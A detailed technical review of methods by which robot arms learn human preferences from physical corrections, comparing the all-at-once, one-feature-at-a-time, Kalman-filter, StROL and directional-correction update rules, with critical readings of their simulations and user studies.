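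The arm's springiness can limit the updates. If the person holds the mug at a fixed height, she needs less force as the planned path comes down to meet her hand, so the updates shrink. The updates don't shrink this way if she keeps applying a steady force.

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, worked out when a push brings the estimate closer to the truth. Two of them, Bajcsy and Losey, had worked on the original method. They treated the learning rule as a dynamical system whose resting point should be the person's true weights. If e is the current error in the weights and g is the direction of the update, the error shrinks when

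α²‖g‖² − 2α (e·g) < 0

For a single weight, this means the step must go in the right direction and be less than twice the remaining error. In the mug example, the true weight is 0.30. If the person pushes twice as hard as she should, the count along the intended trajectory is 0.70, the weight jumps to 0.60, and the arm drops too low. She lifts it, again twice as hard as she should, and the weight returns to zero. The plan can alternate between 0.40 and 0.70 for as long as she keeps correcting it, without settling at 0.55. Mehta and colleagues describe the same failure in an arm that swings between avoiding and approaching a pitcher because the user overcorrects.

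Like the preference perceptron, the rule keeps no record of uncertainty, so the hundredth push can change a weight as much as the first. In an example from Losey and O'Malley, someone pushes a robot arm away from her laptop, which is near a table. The robot learns to avoid both, though it has good evidence only about the laptop. If it tracked its uncertainty, it could stay uncertain about the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) add in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that even the most likely estimate may not be very likely.

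Under the simplified rule, the robot also learns nothing when the person leaves it alone, because a torque of zero means no difference in feature counts and so no update. The original formulation treats a torque of zero as an observation, so someone who watches the mug go by without touching it gives some evidence that she is content. Wang and Fitzgerald make the related complaint that learning from corrections in general makes too little use of what the robot was doing before the person stepped in.

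### Simulations against fuller and simpler methods

Losey and colleagues simulated a point robot carrying a cup across a plane to test how much the approximations reduce performance. The robot's initial objective included only path length, so it planned a straight line, but the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. She guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far from her preferred path.

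Losey and colleagues compared their robot with one that solved the QMDP and kept a full belief. To make that possible, they allowed only two values for the table weight, 0 and 1, and gave the correct value, 1, a starting probability of 10%. They also set α so that both robots would learn the same amount from a first push by a person who followed the noisily rational model.

The QMDP robot learned faster and had less regret than the robot using the online method, partly because the person had to correct it at one fewer timestep. Both had far less regret than a robot that used impedance control and learned nothing. The simulated person in this test steered towards her own path, although both robots were designed for a person who chose pushes by their Q-values. When she chose pushes that way, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the QMDP and 0.62 for the online method. Losey and colleagues call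 this difference negligible compared with the gap to impedance control.

That seems fair for this task, but the task was easy. It had one unknown weight, the QMDP had only two candidates to choose between, and α was well matched to the problem. The offline solution, which the article calls a gold standard, is itself a QMDP approximation and never acts to gather information. The test therefore measures how much the later approximations reduce performance, but not how much the QMDP approximation does. A robot that solved the full POMDP might do better than both, but nobody could compute that solution for comparison.

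Another simulation compared learning with path deformation. This time the straight path crossed a laptop, and the person wanted the cup to go around it. Both robots converted pushes into intended trajectories with the same formula. One adopted the intended trajectory as its plan, while the other used it to update the weight on the laptop and then replanned. After four corrections, the learning robot followed the person's preferred path without help. The deforming robot accumulated local bends, and the person had to correct it more often and with more effort. (One sentence in the article says that learning took more effort, but the figure and the article's conclusion both say it took less.)

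When a person pushes the robot off its path beside the laptop, the deforming robot only reshapes that stretch. The learning robot infers from the push that the laptop matters, and its planner can then work out the rest of the detour. This advantage depends on the learning robot having a feature for the laptop. Without one, it might not go where the person pushed it, whereas the deforming robot still would.

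### Ten people and a seven-jointed arm

Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the method with people, using a JACO2, a seven-jointed arm made by Kinova. They recruited ten members of the Berkeley community, five men and five women aged 18 to 34. All had technical backgrounds, but none had used this arm before. Each person worked with a learning robot and with an impedance-controlled one, which ran the same software with the weight update switched off. To account for people improving with practice, the researchers varied which robot came first.

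After a practice task, participants did three tasks in which the arm carried a cup for 15 seconds and made a mistake. It tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Participants attempted each task twice with each robot. The objective had two features, the robot's velocity and the feature that mattered for the task, so the robot had only one weight to learn.

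The researchers set the desired motion for each task themselves because they could not measure what each person really wanted. They recorded the total torque people applied, how long people spent pushing, and a task cost, which was the gap between the arm's motion and the best trajectory, measured on the feature that needed correcting.

The learning robot did better on all three measures, and on torque and time it did better in every task. The reported p-values were below 0.0001 for each measure, but they probably overstate the certainty. The analysis has 116 degrees of freedom, which is the number that results from treating the 120 trials as separate observations, although they came from only ten people. This is unlikely to matter much for torque and time, where the effects were large, but the effect on task cost was smaller.

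Participants also filled in a survey after working with each robot. The table gives their average ratings on a seven-point scale, arranged so that higher is always better for the robot.

| Survey topic | Impedance | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Robot collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
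| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

The survey tests count each person once, so the first three rows are solid evidence that these ten people preferred the learning robot. Part of the difference came from the choice of comparison, since an arm that always returns to the wrong path can hardly seem to understand the person correcting it. The study did not compare the learning robot with path deformation or the parameter-based method from the previous section, either of which would have been a stronger baseline.

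Bajcsy and colleagues had also expected people to find the learning robot more predictable, but the ratings show no such gain. One participant said that the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". Another comment was that, after a hard enough push, "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode". A planner could give that impression when a weight crosses a threshold. In the first section's example, the robot keeps to the direct path until the weight on closeness reaches 0.4, then switches to the low path. Someone pushing that arm would see no change in its plan until the weight reached 0.4, when the plan would change a lot.

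Practice didn't clearly help either. On their second attempt, people did marginally better with the impedance robot but not with the learning one. The researchers thought this might mean that the impedance robot is easier to get used to. It always does the same thing, so a person can learn how hard to hold it. The learning robot's response depends on weights that the person can't see and has to infer from how the arm moves and resists.

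When each task had only one unknown weight, the robot could get the size of a correction wrong but could not attribute it to the wrong feature. That second error becomes possible with several unknown weights. For example, if a push meant to change the cup's height also tilts it, the all-at-once rule changes the weights for both height and tilt.

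## Learning one feature at a time

If a person lowers a cup and accidentally tilts it, the robot learns both changes under the all-at-once rule, so the robot may carry the cup low and tilted after she lets go. This is unintended learning, a change in the weights caused by a part of the correction the person did not mean. She then has to correct the tilt, and that push may lift the cup again.

Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. The robot assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, guesses which one, and updates only that feature's weight. Losey and colleagues later described the derivation, a simulation and the user study in full.

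### Finding the intended feature

The difference in feature counts between the intended trajectory ξ_h and the robot's plan ξ_r is ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). If the person changed just the one feature she meant to change, only one entry of ΔΦ would be nonzero. In practice several entries are nonzero, and the robot has to infer which feature she meant to change.

Losey and colleagues start from what a perfect correction would look like. The robot's plan is the best path under its current weights, so a small change to the weight on feature i would give a slightly different plan with slightly different feature counts. The direction of that change is

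J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ_i

If the person thinks that only weight i is wrong, and corrects the arm perfectly, ΔΦ will point along J_i. Real corrections point only roughly that way, so the robot uses a noisily rational model again:

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp |J_i · ΔΦ|

The robot picks the feature with the largest |J_i · ΔΦ|. It uses the absolute value because the person may want either more or less of a feature.

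To compute J_i, the robot would have to find out how its planner's answer shifts with each weight, which takes too long while someone is pushing. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. They replace J_i with a vector that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The product J_i · ΔΦ is then simply the i-th entry of ΔΦ, so the most likely feature is the one whose count changed most, in either direction. The robot keeps that entry, sets the others to zero, and otherwise updates as before:

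θ_new = θ_old + α (0, …, ΔΦ_i, …, 0)

The table compares the two rules on two invented pushes, with α = 2. In both, the person wants the cup lower and isn't trying to tilt it.

| Push | Change in closeness | Change in uprightness | All-at-once update | One-at-a-time update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight tilt | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.30, −0.10 | +0.30, 0 |
| Large tilt | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.30, −0.40 | 0, −0.40 |

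With the slight tilt, the one-at-a-time robot learns exactly what she meant. With the large tilt, it wrongly learns that she wants the cup tilted and learns nothing about height. The all-at-once robot makes the same mistake about the tilt but also learns to go lower. The one-at-a-time rule therefore helps only when the intended feature changes more than any other feature.

Comparing changes in this way makes sense only if the features share a scale. If the robot measured height in metres and tilt in degrees, a push that lowered the cup by 0.15 metres and tilted it by 5 degrees would register as a correction to the tilt, and so would almost any other push. Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 is not quite enough, because an ordinary push might move one feature through half its range and barely change another. Losey and colleagues normalise their features to have the same sensitivity. Bad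 scaling is also a problem for the all-at-once rule, where it makes a feature's update the wrong size, but when the robot learns one feature at a time, it can send the whole update to the wrong feature.

The robot chooses which feature to learn at every timestep, so a person can correct the height and then the angle within one trip. However, the robot can also learn an unintended tilt this way. Suppose that, after the push with the slight tilt, she keeps holding the cup where it is. As the planned height approaches the height of her hand, the small difference in uprightness becomes the largest remaining change, and by the rule as written the robot starts to learn it. She can avoid this by letting go promptly, but the rule sets no minimum change below which the robot ignores a feature.

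### A simulated person with a biased hand

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules on their simulated point robot, which was again carrying a cup of coffee. The objective had three features: path length, the coffee's height above the table, and the coffee's distance from the person. The weight on path length was fixed, and the robot started with the other two weights at 0. Their true values were 0.5 for the table and 0 for the person, so the robot had to learn only the table weight.

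The two rules produced identical behaviour when the simulated person made exact corrections, as in the earlier simulations, because her corrections gave the robot no reason to change the weight on its distance from her.

The noisy person's corrections varied at random around the perfect ones, with a bias towards her own body, so she tended to pull the coffee towards herself while lowering it. Over 100 simulations, she had to correct the all-at-once robot at an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56, about a third fewer. The all-at-once robot had wrongly learned early on that she wanted the coffee near her, and she spent part of the remaining trip undoing that.

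This is good evidence that the rule can work as derived, but the test conditions favored it. Only one weight was wrong, as the rule assumes, and the unwanted pull was apparently small enough for the robot to identify the right feature most of the time. Real people trying to lower a cup might tilt it more than they lower it, which could lead the robot to pick the wrong feature.

### Twelve people, two rules and two tasks

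The user study tested the rules on the same JACO2 arm as the 2017 experiment. Twelve members of the Berkeley community took part, eleven of them with technical backgrounds and none with experience of this arm. The objective contained path length, distance from the table and the cup's orientation. In one task only the table weight was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high but at the right angle. In the other, the table and orientation weights were both wrong, so the robot also held the cup at the wrong angle. The study had a 2-by-2 design in which every participant did both tasks with both rules, in varied order.

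Before each task, the researchers showed participants the robot's starting path and the path they should teach it. They also told participants which rule the robot was using and how the two rules differed, so that no one had to discover this partway through a task. They did not tell participants to correct one thing at a time.

The table compares how the one-at-a-time and all-at-once robots performed. The height and angle rows describe the path the robot would plan with its final weights.

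| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights against the true ones | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup's angle on the final plan | Better | Better |
| Cup's height on the final plan | Worse | Better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time people spent correcting | No significant effect | No significant effect |

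When both weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended with a better objective by every measure. The researchers scored the final weights by their dot product with the true weights, which gives weights that are too large a higher score than correct ones. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), learning them exactly scores 0.5 and learning (1, 1) scores 1. But the result does not depend on that score, because the one-at-a-time robot also did better on the regret of the final plan and on the separate measures of height and angle.

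Although the one-feature rule was built for cases where one feature is wrong, it did best when two were wrong. A likely reason is that accidental corrections could do more harm to the all-at-once robot's learning in that task. If someone lowers the cup and accidentally tilts it further, she makes an existing error worse. Partway through the task, the average match between the all-at-once robot's learned weights and the true weights dipped, which Losey and colleagues attribute to people accidentally teaching it the wrong thing and having to undo it. With the one-feature rule, people could work on the height and the angle in turn.

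When people needed to correct only the cup's height, the one-at-a-time robot was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. Losey and colleagues call this surprising. The push with the large tilt suggests an explanation. Whenever the angle changed more than the height, the one-at-a-time robot learned nothing about height at that timestep, while the all-at-once robot learned something about height from every push that changed it. Losey and colleagues conclude that it is not yet clear which rule is better for a simple task. The one-at-a-time rule had a clear advantage in the simulation, where only one weight was also wrong, so the simulated person's mistakes may have been too mild.

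The drop in wrong-direction updates was highly significant for both weights, but part of it comes from making fewer updates overall. The all-at-once robot can change two weights at each timestep and the one-at-a-time robot only one, so even a robot that picked one feature at random would make fewer updates in both the wrong and right directions. The final angle and the two-error results are better evidence that the one-at-a-time robot chose features sensibly.

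The choice of rule had no significant effect on the total force people applied or on how long they spent pushing, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall. Learning one feature at a time mainly improved the objective the robot had at the end of the trip. This improvement matters most if the robot keeps its weights for the next trip, which the study did not test.

In the survey, participants rated the robot that learned one feature at a time as better at updating the right aspects of the task (p = 0.031) and less likely to learn things they would have to undo (p < 0.01). Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether they had taught the task successfully or how easy it was to undo a mistake.

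Telling people the rule makes these ratings harder to interpret. One survey item asked whether the robot had wrongly updated aspects that the participant did not want to change. Participants who had just been told that the robot updates one aspect at a time had a reason to answer no, whatever the arm did. Knowing the rule may also have improved their teaching by leading them to correct one feature at a time. The study fairly tests the rule with informed teachers, but a visitor who corrects a robot in someone's home will not know which rule it uses.

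The original paper's abstract reports that people teaching one feature at a time perform better, "especially in tasks that require changing multiple features" (reprinted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, a 2018 news item from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI). For the task with one error, the detailed results support a weaker claim.

### Two changes in one push

Sometimes a person means to change two things at once. She may take hold of a tilted cup that is travelling too high, and lower and straighten it in one movement. If closeness rises by 0.15 and uprightness by 0.12, the all-at-once rule correctly raises both weights, by 0.30 and 0.24. The one-at-a-time rule raises only the closeness weight. It may raise the uprightness weight at later timesteps, once the plan is low enough for the angle to become the larger difference, but she has to keep holding the cup until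 then.

Mehta and colleagues name this slowness as the rule's main drawback, and they tested the rule in a later study with more features. Twelve people taught a Franka arm to carry a cup around a plate and a pitcher, in tasks with three or four features. One robot used the one-at-a-time rule, and another used StROL, which adds a correction term trained in advance to the robot's usual update. People spent less time correcting the StROL robot, and it ended with lower regret. Some people corrected the one-at-a-time robot for a long time and still left it with high regret, and others gave up after a few corrections.

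StROL had a head start in this comparison because its training covered three or four likely sets of preferences, including the right answers to two of the three tasks. In a simulation where that advance information was wrong, its regret did not differ significantly from the one-at-a-time rule's. The user study showed that the one-at-a-time rule frustrated some teachers, but it left out the plain all-at-once rule, so it can't show whether the one-at-a-time rule keeps its 2018 advantage with four features.

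### Longer lists of features

Losey and colleagues tested only two or three features, all easy for people to understand, and say that larger sets need further work. A rough calculation shows how more features make errors more likely. Suppose a correction changes the intended feature by 0.15 and also changes each other feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.075. With one other feature, there is about a 5% chance that it changes by more than 0.15 and the robot updates it instead. With ten others that vary independently, the chance that at least one changes by more than 0.15 is about 37%.

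More features also hurt the all-at-once rule. With α = 2, each of the ten unwanted weights typically moves by 0.15, for a combined change of about 0.47, which is larger than the 0.30 she intended. No study so far has established which of the two rules extra features hurt more.

The robot could instead consider every combination of features that the person might have meant, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Ten features give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, whereas the one-at-a-time rule compares only ten or twenty candidates. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, face the same problem when learning from demonstrations. They use a language model to narrow the search to features likely to matter for the task. Their robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, tells the person which ones it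 is unsure about, and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. After a push that lowered and tilted the cup, a robot could in principle ask about the tilt, but the person would have to answer in the middle of the trip.

### Features that move together

A person who accidentally tilts the cup while pushing the arm may tilt it one way on one push and the other way on the next, so later corrections can undo the error. Correlated features are harder because the side effect is the same every time. Suppose every push away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table's edge, and the edge feature always changes more. A robot that learns one feature at a time will then learn about the edge on every push, rather than the laptop.

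The full derivation would handle some of these cases better than the shortcut, which treats each feature as separate and so ignores which features change together. Suppose that giving more weight to closeness makes the planner lower the cup and also carry it further from the person, because of the way the arm reaches the table. The true J for closeness then has entries for both features, say 1 and 0.6. The person pushes the arm so that closeness rises by 0.15, distance from her rises by 0.10, and uprightness falls by 0.17. Under the shortcut, uprightness wins. Under the full derivation, closeness scores 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.21, because a person lowering the cup would be expected to increase the distance too. Distance scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.19, and uprightness still scores 0.17 if it is unconnected to the other features, so closeness wins.

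Even the full version can't separate two explanations that predict the same push. Ngui and colleagues ran into this problem with robots that learn new features from guided movements. They placed a harmless cup next to a laptop and moved the simulated robot away from the laptop. All of their models learned to avoid the area around both objects, although only the laptop mattered. When the researchers kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model learned something close to the right feature, because only the laptop had changed. They produced all of these examples themselves and have yet to test whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop, which would also be awkward to do while an arm is carrying coffee over it.

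Words may be a more natural way to resolve the ambiguity. *Masked IRL*, a 2025 method for demonstrations, has a language model compare a demonstration with the shortest path to work out what a vague instruction such as "stay away" refers to. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, handles corrections during a task by combining a push with what the person says as she makes it. One language model picks out the one or more features her words concern. Another proposes how much to change each of their weights and gives a confidence for each proposal. The robot mostly follows a proposal when the confidence is high and relies more on the push when it is low. Weights on features she did not mention hardly change. If she says "lower" while making the push with the large tilt, the robot can raise the weight on closeness and leave the weight on uprightness alone, even though the push changed uprightness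 more.

Choosing the right features did not always make the learned weights much more accurate. In a simulated arm task, a person had to push the arm away from its goal to avoid an obstacle. Learning from pushes alone gave an error in the weights of 0.1018. Using the person's words only to select features reduced the error to just 0.1000, while the full method reduced it to 0.0444. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, selection alone cut the error from 0.59 to 0.30, and the full method cut it to 0.08. The one-at-a-time rule uses the push to decide both which weight to change and how far to move it. In the arm task, the size of the push seems to have been a poor guide to how far the weights should move, even when the robot knew which ones to change.

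Abi Nader and colleagues also had 15 people teach a simulated car with a steering wheel and speech. The full method had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.58 for steering alone and 0.57 for speech alone. Participants rated it as more understanding than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use. Some gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The study did not include the one-at-a-time rule, which needs no speech and almost no computing. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each spoken correction took roughly three to six seconds, which is a long delay for an arm that finishes carrying a cup in 15 seconds.

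## Noisy and biased corrections: three methods

Even when a push changes the right weight, its size or direction can be wrong. In the earlier mug example, the robot's path had a closeness count of 0.40 + θ/2 and the person wanted 0.55, so the right weight was 0.30. Her pushes may land randomly above or below 0.55, which is noise. She may press too hard every time, which is a steady bias. She may also push the wrong way, lifting the mug when it needed to go down, because she misjudged where the arm was heading.

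A fixed learning rate works badly when corrections are noisy. With α = 2 and one update per push, each push sets the weight to 0.30 plus twice that push's error in the count, regardless of earlier pushes. If her errors are typically 0.05, the weight is still off by about 0.10 after a hundred pushes. The one-at-a-time rule determines which weight changes, but it doesn't solve this problem.

### A learning rate for each weight

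In 2018, Losey and O'Malley replaced the fixed learning rate with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity here is the person's weights, and each corrected trajectory serves as a measurement of them. Besides its best estimate of θ, the robot stores a covariance matrix P, whose diagonal holds the variance of each weight. The filter uses a transition model and an observation model:

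θ_t = θ_(t−1) + m, where m ~ Normal(0, M)

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*) + n, where n ~ Normal(0, N)

The transition model lets the weights drift a little between corrections, because people may not know exactly what they want. In the observation model, ξ* is the best trajectory under the person's weights, and n is the error she makes in guiding the arm to it. This model assumes more than coactive learning, which only requires that a correction improve on the robot's plan.

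The update has the same form as before, with a matrix K, the Kalman gain, in place of α:

θ_new = θ + K (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

K = (P + M)Hᵀ [H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

P_new = (I − KH)(P + M)

H measures how much the feature counts of the best trajectory change as the weights change. For the mug it is 0.5, because the count is 0.40 + θ/2. Suppose the person's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, so N is 0.0025, and her preferences don't drift, so M is zero. The table shows how the same push, with a count difference of 0.15, affects an uncertain weight and a settled one.

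| Weight | Variance before | Gain | Change in weight | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1 | 1.98 | 0.297 | 0.0099 |
| Settled | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |

A weight's variance starts at 1 and falls to 0.001 after about ten pushes. By then the filter has in effect averaged the ten pushes, so the typical error in the weight has fallen from 0.10 to about 0.03.

If M stays at zero, the robot becomes harder to correct over time. After a hundred pushes the gain is about 0.02, and someone who has changed her mind would need many more pushes to change the weight. Setting M to 0.001 prevents this because the gain levels off at about 0.54. The designer has to choose between a robot that averages out mistakes and one that still responds to a new preference.

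Knowing the variances also lets the robot choose which situations to learn from. The covariance update doesn't depend on which correction the person gives, so the robot can compute in advance how much uncertainty each situation would remove. Losey and O'Malley had the robot choose the starting position or object arrangement that would leave the smallest P. Situations with a large H are best. If a weight's variance is 0.01, one push halves it when H is 0.5 but lowers it by only 4% when H is 0.1. In the extreme case, a laptop is so far from the robot's path that small corrections don't change the laptop feature at all.

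Once corrections stop, the robot can use the same variances to plan cautiously. It takes its best estimate of the weights and versions one standard deviation away in each direction, finds the best reward available under each, and plans for the version where that reward is lowest. Suppose it estimates the weight for crossing a table at a mildly favourable 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It then plans as if the weight were −0.3 and goes around the table. This is a shortcut for finding the trajectory with the best worst-case reward, which was too hard to compute for an arm, and the two methods can choose different trajectories.

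Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only in simulation, with an arm carrying coffee near a laptop and a table in 48 arrangements. In each correction, the simulated person moved the waypoint with the largest error towards its place on her ideal path. Over 100 runs, the filter learned the weights faster and with less regret than the preference perceptron. Choosing the arrangements helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly.

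They call this feedback biased because it violates the filter's assumption that errors are random. The bias is mild, though, because the corrections shrink to zero as the robot's path approaches the ideal one. They did not simulate a person who always presses too hard and so doesn't stop at the right place.

The comparison also doesn't show whether a shrinking learning rate helps. To keep the test fair, the researchers set the perceptron's rate at each step to the average of the Kalman gains, so the test mainly shows the value of treating weights separately. A shrinking rate can hurt when corrections are too small. If the mug's owner closes half the gap with each push and makes no random errors, ten pushes leave an error in the weight of 0.0003 with the fixed rate and about 0.05 with the no-drift filter.

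The method learns between attempts and would be difficult to use during a task because computing H is slow. Losey and colleagues later avoided this calculation in the one-at-a-time rule.

### Training the update rule on mistakes

StROL, by Mehta and colleagues, keeps the real-time update but modifies it in advance so that a wider range of pushes moves the weights closer to their true values.

The modification relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so a system that lowers it at every step heads for the target. Mehta and colleagues used the squared length of the error, e = θ* − θ, where θ* is the person's true weights. An update of αg changes the error to e − αg, and requiring its squared length to fall gives the condition stated earlier for when a push helps:

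α²‖g‖² − 2α (e·g) < 0

With two weights, the new estimate has to land inside the circle centred on the true weights and passing through the old estimate. Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that achieve this a basin of attraction.

To enlarge the basin, StROL adds the output of a small neural network, ĝ, to the designer's original update. It trains the network offline with simulated people. It first draws a set of true weights from a prior, which describes likely preferences. It then computes the push that would best teach those weights and adds random noise, plus a steady bias if the designer wants one. Finally, it adjusts the network to make the left side of the condition, summed over many such pushes, as negative as possible.

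That sum is the squared error after the update minus the squared error before it, and the network can affect only the error after. If its output were unlimited, the best network would therefore use a single push to move the estimate all the way to the average of the weights that could have produced that push, with more likely weights counting for more. Suppose the prior allows only −1 (avoid the laptop) and +1 (ignore it), with equal odds, and a push indicates the person's weight with noise of standard deviation 0.5. A push that indicates 0.5 would move the estimate to 0.96. This is very accurate if the person wanted +1 and pushed weakly, but far off if she wanted 0.5.

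Mehta and colleagues therefore cap the network's output at the length of the original update. The network can redirect, double or cancel an update but can't outweigh it, and it adds nothing when nobody pushes the robot. They acknowledge that the designer has to tune the cap. A loose cap prevents people from teaching preferences outside the prior, while StROL makes little difference with a tight one.

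In one test, 100 simulated people each corrected a robot arm for five timesteps to send it to a cup or a plate. StROL was trained assuming that corrections had random errors of 25% of the largest possible push and no bias. When the simulated people matched those assumptions, StROL had significantly lower regret than the plain gradient rule, the one-at-a-time rule and a rule that ignores pushes its features can't explain. It kept this advantage as the people became more erratic. With the wrong prior mentioned earlier, StROL was no longer significantly better than any of the three rules (p = 0.40, 0.30 and 0.31).

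The other simulation had a robot car infer what 250 simulated drivers behind it wanted. StROL again outperformed the other methods when the drivers behaved roughly as they had in training. With greater noise and bias, it was no longer significantly better than the gradient rule, though the result was close (p = 0.051).

These results suggest that an accurate prior matters more for the arm than an accurate model of people's mistakes. In the 12-person study described earlier, the network had trained only on simulated pushes with 25% noise and no bias. It worked with real people without further training, and participants rated StROL as more intuitive to teach and better at learning than the two rules it was compared with. The significance tests pool all three tasks, so they don't show how much of the gain remained on the task outside the prior.

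### Using only the direction of a push

A person who can't judge how hard to push may still know which way the arm should go. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, designed a method that uses only this information. It requires each correction a, a change to the robot's motor commands, to point in a direction that would improve the motion by the person's own standards:

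∇R(ξ_r; θ*) · a > 0

∇R is the direction in which changing the commands raises the reward fastest. The correction can be up to 90 degrees away from it, so half of all directions are acceptable. When a method also uses the size of a push, the range of acceptable corrections shrinks as the robot improves. For example, if the mug is one centimetre too high, pushing it down three centimetres leaves it two centimetres too low, even though the direction of the push was correct.

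For an objective that is a weighted sum of features, the condition becomes a linear inequality, h·θ* + b < 0, where the robot can compute h and b from its own plan and the correction. With two weights, the boundary is a straight line in the plane of possible weights, and the robot discards all the weights on one side of it.

The line always passes through the robot's current guess. The robot's plan is the best one under that guess, so a small change to the plan in any direction barely changes its score. The guess therefore lies exactly on the boundary between objectives under which the push helps and those under which it hurts. To make sure each cut removes a lot of the remaining region, the robot takes its next guess from the middle of it. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region.

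With one weight, this is a binary search. Suppose the mug's closeness weight lies between 0 and 1, and the true value is 0.30. The robot tries 0.5 and carries the mug too low, so the person pushes up and the robot keeps the range from 0 to 0.5. It tries 0.25, the person pushes down, and it keeps 0.25 to 0.5. Upward pushes at 0.375 and 0.3125 leave a range of 0.25 to 0.3125.

For r weights, the guarantee is that each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. If every weight starts within R of zero, the volume shrinks to (2ε)^r, that of a box with sides of 2ε, within

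K = r log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

corrections. Jin and colleagues' simulated arm had five weights with R = 4 and ε = 0.1, so K was 83. With ten weights it would be about 350. (For two weights the stated fraction of a half is slightly too optimistic, since a line through the centre of a triangle can leave 5/9 of its area.)

The remaining region can have a small volume and still leave some weights uncertain. If all the pushes concern the mug's height, the region may become a thin sliver that fixes the height weight precisely but leaves the tilt weight almost unconstrained. Regret bounds for coactive learning don't guarantee accurate weights either, since a robot can have low regret with the wrong ones. In Jin and colleagues' simulations, the robot's path was correct after about 10 corrections, while the weights took about 20.

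An experiment compared the directional method with the standard rule, using simulated pushes of three fixed sizes. The standard rule learned fastest from the largest pushes, but its regret rose sharply after 30 corrections, apparently because the pushes were too big for the small errors that remained. With the smallest pushes, it avoided this rise but learned slowly. The directional method reached the true weights every time.

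Seventeen volunteers then taught a simulated robot arm and a simulated quadrotor to get past obstacles, by pressing keys.

| Measure | Directional | Standard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per success | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per success | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The interface may have favoured the directional method, because people set the size of a correction by how long they held a key, which is probably harder to judge than how hard they push on a robot's arm. The robot also restarted the task after each update in these experiments, although Jin and colleagues describe a version that continues from wherever the robot is.

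### Learning a safety limit from physical pushes

A later study, *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), did use pushes on a real arm while it moved. It applied the cutting idea to model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The robot knows its task but has to learn a safety constraint, such as how far it may tilt a pot of water in each part of the room.

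This method assumes that people step in before the robot does something unsafe, and that they care more about safety as the danger gets closer. Each correction therefore rules out possible constraints in two ways. The direction of the push rules out some, and its timing rules out every constraint under which the robot's plan was already unsafe at that moment. The robot can calculate beforehand the maximum number of corrections it will need before it either finds an acceptable constraint or reports that its range of constraints probably doesn't contain one.

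In a simulated pendulum task, the method needed about 12 corrections, compared with about 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction. In a second experiment, fifteen people taught a Franka arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. When someone took hold of the arm, its motors went slack, and the robot used the displacement of its hand as the direction of the correction. A trial succeeded if more than 50 grams of water went into the sink. People succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of 6.9 corrections in the successful ones. This experiment didn't include a competing method, so it shows that physical pushes can supply usable directions but not that discarding their size helped.

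Xie and colleagues identify wrong cuts due to human mistakes as the main cause of failure in their user studies. In one trial with a simulated drone, a participant mistakenly pressed "up" near the start and never managed to correct the drone's path.

### What breaks each method

The three methods tolerate different mistakes.

| | Kalman filter | StROL | Directional corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
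| Assumption about error | Random, of known size, zero on average | Similar to the mistakes simulated in training | Any size, if the average direction is an improvement |
| Random noise | Averages it out | Reduces it, given a good prior | Averages several pushes before each cut |
| Always pushing too hard | Learns the wrong weight | Can compensate if trained for it | Unaffected |
| One push the wrong way | Later pushes dilute it | Can move the estimate away from the truth | Can exclude the true weights for good |

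Steady bias is the worst case for the Kalman filter. If the mug's owner always presses it to a count of 0.60 instead of 0.55, the estimate settles at 0.40 rather than 0.30. After ten pushes, the filter's standard deviation is 0.03, although the error is 0.10. A planner that relies on those variances to decide where to be cautious would then be cautious about the wrong things.

The directional method ignores excess force, but a steady pull to one side can still cause errors. If a person drags the cup towards herself whenever she lowers it, and this harms the task more than the lowering helps, every push points the wrong way and averaging won't fix it. Unless the robot first scales the pushes to equal length, averaging also makes their size matter again, because one hard push in the wrong direction can outweigh two gentle ones in the right direction.

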